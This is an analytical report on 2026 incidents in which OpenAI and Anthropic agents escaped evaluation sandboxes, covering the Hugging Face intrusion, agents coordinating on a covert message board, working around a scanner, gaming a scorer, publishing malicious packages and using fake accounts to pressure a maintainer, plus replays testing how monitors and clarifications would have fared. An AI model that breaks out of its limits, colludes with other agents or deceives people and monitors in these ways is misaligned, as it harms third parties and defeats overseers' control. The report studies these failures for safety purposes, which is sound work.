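In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got past the limits on their access at least three times. After each incident the company paused part of its work and added safeguards, so each later incident tested the earlier safeguards. A fix that closed the known routes past those limits failed within days. Monitoring generalised better. OpenAI had not switched it on for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but in September the monitoring flagged a different model within 15 minutes.

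### The long-running model

OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work on a single problem for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, it often kept looking for a way out, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

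In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model. It was told to post the result only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to a public GitHub repository. After trying for an hour, the model got past the sandbox and posted the result there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

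The sandbox, the scanner and OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations were all in place but missed the problem. The scanner checked one action at a time, while the problem lay in the whole sequence of actions, which OpenAI had no monitor to follow.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes before letting staff use the model again:

- It turned the failures into new evaluations, aiming to match the length and variety of real sessions.
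- It trained the model to remember its instructions, which kept it within bounds during longer sessions.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.
- It gave users better ways to inspect a long session and to see when the monitor had stepped in.

OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-derived evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. This would be a valuable finding because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of a failure can improve results on the matching test and little else. But OpenAI doesn't give evaluation scores, before-and-after rates of misbehaviour, or the number of sessions. It also made three other changes at about the same time, any of which could have made the model safer. Comparing scores with real-world rates of misbehaviour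 for several versions of the model, all under the same monitor, would show whether the evaluations predict behaviour.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Here too, OpenAI gives no figures for the number of tasks, the share of misbehaviour caught or the false alarms. The replay was also a repeat test, since it used the kind of incident that had shaped the safeguards.

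The severity ratings are open to question. In one missed case, the model connected to its user's other machines and tried to reach other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every program it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The low rating reflects that lucky outcome, and the same command could have done serious damage on a machine that was responding normally.

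Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It is hard to know how reassuring this is without the number of sessions. By the rule of three, even if 300 sessions passed without serious circumvention, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per session, at 95% confidence.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The new monitor covered staff use of a long-running model. In July, a different research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, drove a break-in at Hugging Face during evaluations that had no such monitor.

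OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the evaluation, ExploitGym, as a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied on sandboxes without internet access and intended each agent to work alone.

| Date | What the agents did | How people responded |
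|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Explored the research network, which set off a security alert | Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
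| 4–6 July | Overloaded the shared service, over which they had gained administrator control | OpenAI closed the known routes and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations on 7 July and did not notice |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
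| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and, on 20 July, to connect them with the intrusion |

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the company's early July fix blocked the vulnerable routes, removed a credential that many agents shared and restricted the requests they could make. Within about a day of the restart, agents had restored both the message board and their internet access by other means. They were the same kind of agent, using the same service for the same purpose, so the fix failed at near transfer, much as a ban on one deletion command fails.

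The fix also didn't change the behaviour the agents had already learned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board was working. When it reviewed that training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems outside their task, and that they did this more often as training went on.

The alert on 27 June, by contrast, worked, and responders identified the message board. But they had no clear rule for when to stop a run, and the people who dealt with the outage a week later did not know what the earlier responders had seen. Better detection would not have solved either problem.

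What one agent learned could spread to others that OpenAI had trained separately, and it spread much better than OpenAI's safeguards had. On 19 July, agents running another research model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. There was little reason to leave monitoring out, because although measuring a model's full hacking ability means removing protections that restrict it, a monitor that only reads and raises alarms can stay in place without affecting the measurement.

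The figure of more than a day may make the monitoring look better than it is. OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitoring better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the comparison comes close to testing the monitoring on the same case that was used to improve it. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody had stopped the run after the alert in June.

The evaluations also left out the harness and general instructions used in OpenAI's released products. When OpenAI later tested the models with both included, their measured tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tried it on. Both results are preliminary, and OpenAI does not give absolute break-in rates.

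A 100-fold reduction might still not have prevented the attack. About 700 agents took part, so a proportional cut would leave seven. The agents shared what they discovered, and a few capable ones could have been enough. But many agents joined after reading the others' messages, so fewer instigators might have reduced the number of followers even further.

OpenAI could have removed much of the motive more simply, by withdrawing the tasks its models had never solved or by giving agents an accepted way to report that a task was impossible. Neither change required foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Before the incident, the models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group.

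This would have made it harder to tell whether a new model is more capable than the last, because the hardest tasks are the ones that show it. The pattern may also overstate the effect of a task being impossible. Agents were more likely to find the message board the longer they worked, and they presumably worked longest on tasks they could not solve, so limiting the effort they spent on each task might also have helped.

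### What outside investigators found

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board in under a week.

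Redwood Research and METR found that over 90% of 533 agents active at the height of the attack quickly joined it. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's work to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. A developer that tested the same agents one at a time could have missed this behaviour.

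OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication stemmed from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. If so, the agents applied the skill in new settings without the limits on its use.

According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could already produce the hidden text for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online.

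The choice of safeguard depends on which explanation is right. Hiding the answers better could help if the agents were trying to get them, but it would do little if the agents already had them and were trying to fool the scorer. Giving agents an accepted way to give up on an impossible task would help in either case, which is a good reason to prefer it while the diagnosis remains uncertain.

In about 7% of the session records that METR assessed, an agent had made one command look like another, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and METR saw no case of them reasoning about deceiving people. Still, a monitor that checked only the recorded commands could have missed what they did. The agents often described the deception explicitly in their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning more useful for monitoring and gives developers another reason not to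 penalise what a model writes there.

The investigators had only six days on site. The roughly 1,300 session records they worked from were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that, except where noted, the removals concealed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems or the company's planned fixes. The investigation provides good independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but OpenAI's estimates of what other safeguards would have achieved still rest on the company's own tests.

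### Wider controls and a faster alarm

OpenAI's next response went well beyond the routes the agents had used. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of good behaviour. It did this partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because early tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

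Some of the August measures would work regardless of why an agent leaves its sandbox. OpenAI began running risky code inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also required monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring requirement closed the gap in coverage that had mattered most in July.

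Other measures aimed to change how the agents behave. OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward an agent for identifying a broken task and stopping safely. It also began building exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their task after finding an exposed password. These resemble Anthropic's exercises in accepting failure, which generalised partially, and they may do the same.

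OpenAI also now expects staff responding to its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, letting the June evaluation continue would have required evidence that nothing was wrong.

The next incident occurred on 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and blocked the route the agent had used at two independent layers.

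The isolation failed again in September, this time because of a configuration fault, but the monitoring worked. In July, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. OpenAI had since shut down July's main research model, and the September alarm involved a different model, which was doing a different kind of task and used a different route. This is the best evidence from OpenAI's 2026 incidents that a safeguard prompted by an incident can achieve near transfer. However, it is only one case, and OpenAI had specifically prepared its monitors to catch agents reaching the internet without permission.

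People responded more slowly. If the September alert was in the most severe class, they took about two hours longer than the August rule allowed.

### The November policy

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research work. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, output from frontier models in research also stops.

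Control Room would have saved most of the two and a half hours in the September incident if staff had already decided to stop the agent but could not do so quickly. It would have made little difference if they spent that time working out what the alert meant.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines the new controls in one policy. It divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Each stage uses four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting its access, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, when the model's behaviour is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

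The policy is more general than any of the earlier fixes because it applies to a stage of development, regardless of model or task. A new evaluation should therefore have a monitor before its first incident. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors all frontier-model activity in research and internal use.

Internal use is harder to safeguard because once employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI can no longer rely on isolation, so it relies more on the model's training and on monitors. Before internal use begins, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions. These tests extend the approach it took with the long-running model and have the same weakness, because past sessions contain only situations that have already occurred.

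OpenAI has also begun to address the lack of outside checks. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside OpenAI: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their remit includes safeguards and monitoring systems. This access could let outsiders test claims that METR had to leave aside in its summer investigation.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

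OpenAI's broader lesson from the long-running model is that developers should release capable systems gradually and learn from what happens. Its argument starts from the premise that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything an agent might do, which the statistics of unseen failures support. A developer that waited for complete tests would therefore never release a model, while one that released a model widely without monitoring it would discover failures when they were hardest to contain.

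Limited, monitored use avoids both problems. Few people are exposed to the first failures, and the developer can pause access while it builds tests that it could not have written in advance. If capabilities also grow in small steps, a new kind of failure is likely to appear first in a model that cannot yet do the worst version of it. The long-running model fits this account. It did minor harm by leaking a training method to a public competition, and OpenAI then built new evaluations and a new kind of monitor.

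OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case about regulation, arguing for agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. It also proposes applying lessons from agent incidents across the industry. Some of this has already happened. The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review its own records.

The July incident does not refute this case, because OpenAI was not following its own method. It had launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations, without monitors and with reduced safeguards. But the incident does show a gap in the method. The agents seriously harmed another company during testing, before any deployment, so gradual release came too late to help. The November policy addresses this gap by treating research as a stage with its own risks.

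Critics have also questioned who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, thought the post tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

The company has since moved some way towards his position. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star", so it is not yet a requirement.

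In his response to the long-running model, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing what had happened. He agreed that gradual deployment can work if a developer uses it to find the underlying problem, but argued that a developer that uses it to patch "the marginal issue over and over" will eventually face a serious failure.

In Mowshowitz's view, the underlying problem is that the model puts finishing its task above its instructions and the user's obvious wishes. Training it to remember instructions helps only where it has forgotten them, but this model described its attempts to get around the scanner as it made them. The replay showed that the new monitor caught more of the attempts, but not that the model made fewer. Mowshowitz expected smarter models to find new ways out after OpenAI closed the current ones.

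The Hugging Face incident fits that prediction closely, since agents took about a day to replace the routes OpenAI had closed. OpenAI's review also supports him, because it traced part of the behaviour to rewards during training, which no change to a sandbox can remove.

It is less clear that there is one underlying cause to fix. The same models behaved far better with the instructions and harness of OpenAI's products. The July attack also depended on impossible tasks, a mistaken belief about the scorer and encouragement from other agents. OpenAI calls this a rare combination, and removing any one part might have prevented the attack. This suggests safeguards can work without a complete fix, but many other combinations remain possible, and a developer cannot remove them all one at a time.

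Counting how often agents try to get past their limits, including attempts that safeguards block, would help to show whether OpenAI is fixing the causes of misbehaviour or only patching. Attempts should become less frequent with each new model if it is fixing causes, whereas with patching they will continue but fewer will succeed. The replay results and the September timings both concern how well OpenAI catches misbehaviour, so neither can distinguish between the two.

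A later decision suggests that the problem persisted. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, a trait that had also caused trouble in the long-running model, and OpenAI still had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. This time, though, OpenAI intervened before releasing the model to the public.

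OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble July's, and says its priority is developing general techniques against unforeseen forms of misalignment. Its isolation measures and central stop switch come closest to being general, since neither requires knowing why an agent will misbehave. Monitoring is less general, because someone has to decide what a monitor should treat as suspicious.

OpenAI could use records it already holds to test how well its monitoring generalises. It could run the monitors it had before the first message board appeared in May on the July sessions, and count false alarms on ordinary sessions as well. Nobody had tuned those versions to recognise hundreds of agents organising themselves through a shared service. If they still flagged the July activity, that would be better evidence that the monitoring generalises than any replay with the improved monitors could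 provide.

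## Replaying Anthropic's incidents with other models and monitors

In 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later replayed the incidents with newer models, altered evidence and various monitors to find out what would have prevented the harm. The newer models generally behaved better but still did serious harm in about a third of runs of a rebuilt exercise. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents caught the behaviour reliably. Older monitors had mixed results. One flagged about half of the actions in one attack but only about 1% in another.

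### How a replay works

An investigator can cut off the record of an incident just before the harmful step and let the agent continue from there many times. Another AI model simulates the results of the agent's commands, so that nothing reaches a real system. The investigator then changes one thing, such as the evidence the agent sees or the model that runs it, and compares how often the harm recurs. In the bridge case, if the agent no longer deletes the drawings when their folder is named `bridge-current`, the confusing names were part of the cause. To test a monitor, the investigator can run it on the original record.

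A model restarted in this way continues from decisions that another model may have made, and might never have reached the same position by itself. Rebuilding the incident as a simulation and running it from the beginning avoids this problem. But the simulation may leave out whatever caused the original failure, and the model may detect that it is in a simulation.

### The four incidents

Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, and in August a search of further records found a fourth.

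In all four incidents, the model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional organisation's systems. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The same outside partner had built all the exercises, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
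|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model found a way onto the real internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the real company in four separate runs, copying user data and deleting a user account in the most aggressive one |
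| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and its command to abandon the task did not work | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information |

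In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But if the models' reasoning was also at fault, better isolation would not correct it, and the problem would remain if isolation failed again.

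### Changing the evidence

Anthropic tested whether clearer evidence would have stopped the models. It restarted the Mythos 5 transcript just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the signs. When told bluntly that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

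Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. It acted against the company's site in 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was read-only. A direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. A safeguard designed after the Mythos 5 incident to warn agents that a system is real would therefore have done little to stop Opus 4.7.

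Telling a model which systems it may touch is a more general safeguard, but its effect weakens within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The reminder was still in the model's context, so this problem differs from agents losing instructions when a harness condenses their history. A harness could repeat the limits before each risky action instead of stating them once at the start, though Anthropic did not test whether repeated reminders keep their effect.

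When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of losing its target. When the replay started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. These results support giving agents an accepted way to give up, which might also have helped at OpenAI. But the option has to work when the agent needs it. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times.

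### Changing the model

Anthropic also restarted three of the incidents at the point where the original model had chosen a harmful course, using nine different models. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which a model did not go ahead with it on the next turn.

| Model | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
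| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Opus 5 appeared to have solved the problem in the replay of the Mythos 5 incident but showed no improvement in the replay of the research model's incident, so a developer that replayed only one of them would have misjudged the model. Single-turn replays are also a limited test, because a model that doesn't take an action on one turn may take it on the next.

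For a fuller test, Anthropic rebuilt the incidents as a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It used an internal version of Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor simulates the environment. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. A second set of tasks came from software engineering, data work and IT operations, and a model could complete them only by probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

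| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The problem extends beyond cybersecurity. In ordinary coding tasks, several models tried to leave the sandbox in about half of the runs or more, though nothing in the tasks invited an attack. Hacking exercises do tell the model to attack something, which might explain overstepping there. A company that monitored its agents only during hacking tests would miss the attempts made during coding.

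The newer models' improvement also extends to coding. Anthropic suspects the main cause was its removal of flawed training tasks, which began months before it knew of the incidents. The improvement is therefore not evidence that lessons from these incidents transferred.

Good behaviour in one setting poorly predicted behaviour in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks but did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, but it did less harm than Opus 5 in the hacking exercise. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own figures.

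The hacking rates may be higher than in real use, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often real agents meet impossible tasks with unclear limits. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also concluded, correctly, that at least part of the scenario was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it considered the systems real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in the comparison between Mythos 5 and the newer models than in the rates themselves.

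### Changing the monitor

Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The table shows roughly what share of the agent's actions each monitor flagged or would have blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | 1% | 50% | Flagged the incident, but only from the written reasoning |
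| Offline monitor without the written reasoning | 50% | Not reported | Probably nothing |

The filters against hacking are meant to stop people from using Claude for attacks. They would have ended all three sessions almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. But they would end a legitimate exercise just as quickly, so testers turn them off.

Auto mode provides better evidence about unforeseen failures because Anthropic built it to block dangerous actions in everyday coding. It would have stopped two of the three incidents. It mostly failed on the third, probably because the attack resembled a normal exercise and auto mode's instructions, to prevent over-refusal, allow the intended activities of such exercises.

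In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Auto mode asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row. If each of a model's actions had the same independent chance of being blocked, any three consecutive actions would trigger that question 29% of the time for Mythos 5 and about once in 2,900 times for the research model.

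The offline monitor, which reviews records after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor raised the share of flagged actions from about 1% to about 50%. But in the research model's incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. A developer that hid reasoning from its monitor because of the Mythos 5 incident would therefore have missed the research model's. The developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any alarm from either version, but this would produce more false alarms, and Anthropic does not report how many.

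Another option is to have a fresh copy of the model judge each piece of evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the commands from the incident, one at a time, and they judged 79% to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence when it was not doing the task, so even a monitor built on the same model might do well if it could not see the agent's arguments.

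Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, built after the incidents to block sandbox escapes, catch the behaviour reliably, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It also designed the monitors with these incidents in mind, so the result is much weaker evidence of transfer than auto mode's two out of three.

### The August measures

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the new monitors and the company's other changes. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had briefly paused its own. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved high-risk tests into stronger sandboxes and extended offline monitoring to most internal work by agents.

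Before July, Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents, but for tests it mostly reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Like OpenAI, it had not extended monitoring to the setting where agents were least restricted.

Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Keep the exercise offline by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
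- Let the model search the sandbox for weaknesses first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution.
- State what is in and out of scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that no access exists.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop any run that goes out of scope.

The advice about wording applies beyond a single fault. If a model is told that it has no internet access and then reaches the internet, it has reason to suspect that what it reached is fake. An instruction not to use the internet, however, still makes sense if the sandbox fails to block access.

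Checking beforehand that the exercise had a solution would not have been enough in two of the four incidents, because the exercises became impossible only after the test had started. The research model's target shut down partway through, and the early Opus 4.6 broke its own target. Both models then needed a working way to stop. Written limits may also weaken over a long run, since Mythos 5 quickly stopped following a reminder. Of the listed practices, only monitoring during the test could address either problem, and it still depends on someone having defined the scope correctly.

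### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A related incident happened outside Anthropic, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. The technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, counts 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs.

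In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had left the internet on deliberately, so a fix limited to accidental access would not have helped. Other weaknesses were similar in both cases. Cyber Daily reports that AISI misconfigured the exercises, leaving them with no apparent solution, and did not realise it needed to tell the models to leave real people alone. AISI's tests ended two days before Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, so AISI's incidents were not a failure of Anthropic's new safeguards.

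In its September analysis, Anthropic reported that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four earlier incidents. In the AISI incident, however, the same model used invented identities to deceive a person. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty. Because Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise also drew on AISI's incident, it includes attempts to deceive code reviewers, which a test based only on Anthropic's own records could easily have left out.

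### AISI's replays

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the worst case (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work, written just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four clarifications that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays.

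The other three replays appear to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt sentence ended the original plan every time. The warning's position may explain the difference. Anthropic put the sentence in the latest result the model had read, while AISI put its instruction in a summary of earlier work. With only 25 replays, the true failure rate could be between about 3% and 31%.

A developer who tests a new safeguard by asking the agent whether an action is allowed might get perfect answers from a model that would take the action anyway. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed such a gap between answers and actions. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models clearly showed it.

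The researchers also built 100 new scenarios in which a model had failed at a hacking exercise and could then attack outsiders. Four of the models they tested also appeared in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise.

| Model | Any severe harm (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

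Both tests put Mythos 5 far above the others, which makes that comparison more trustworthy. Their results for the newer models differ greatly, partly because the tests counted different things. For example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs, which Anthropic would have counted as severe harm. The scenarios and auditors also differed. A developer might consider Opus 5 nearly safe based on AISI's figures alone, but refuse to release it based on Anthropic's alone.

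Some OpenAI models failed as well as Claude. GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, while GPT-5.5 made no attempts in 500 runs. However, when GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further where an attack was easier. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly held back because they considered the attack harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason to expect restraint elsewhere.

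### Models that recognise a test

A model that notices it is in a test may attack more readily if it thinks its targets are simulated, or hold back if it suspects that its behaviour is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated that its command results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate may be an overestimate. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models considered this far more often, so their low rates may be underestimates.

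XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the newer models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues do not think their evidence can settle the question. Comparing only the runs in which a model expressed no suspicion could help, though a model can suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had declined across its models, which points towards better training, but that test was also a simulation.

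Until this is resolved, a bad result in a replay is more informative than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated, as Mythos 5 did in the real incidents.

### Incidents found months later

The early Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An AI agent searched the records in July but missed a set that staff later found while collecting material for METR. The research model reached the internet through the same opening after the January incident. If Anthropic had noticed the incident in January, it could have closed that opening before the later break-in.

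Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but with so few known cases, the search could still be missing about half of such incidents (at 95% confidence). The check is also weaker because Anthropic designed the search knowing what the four incidents looked like.

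Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of milder case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

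The October cases are still relevant to how widely the lessons should be applied. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour behind the break-ins unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The October cases don't contradict this for severe forms of that behaviour, but they suggest that Claude is also willing to work around restrictions outside hacking exercises.

Anthropic now includes the rebuilt scenarios in its standard pre-release testing. It acknowledges that its earlier tests did not predict the incidents, because none had given a model both an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It expects that other gaps remain and is adding much longer tasks and tasks with several agents.

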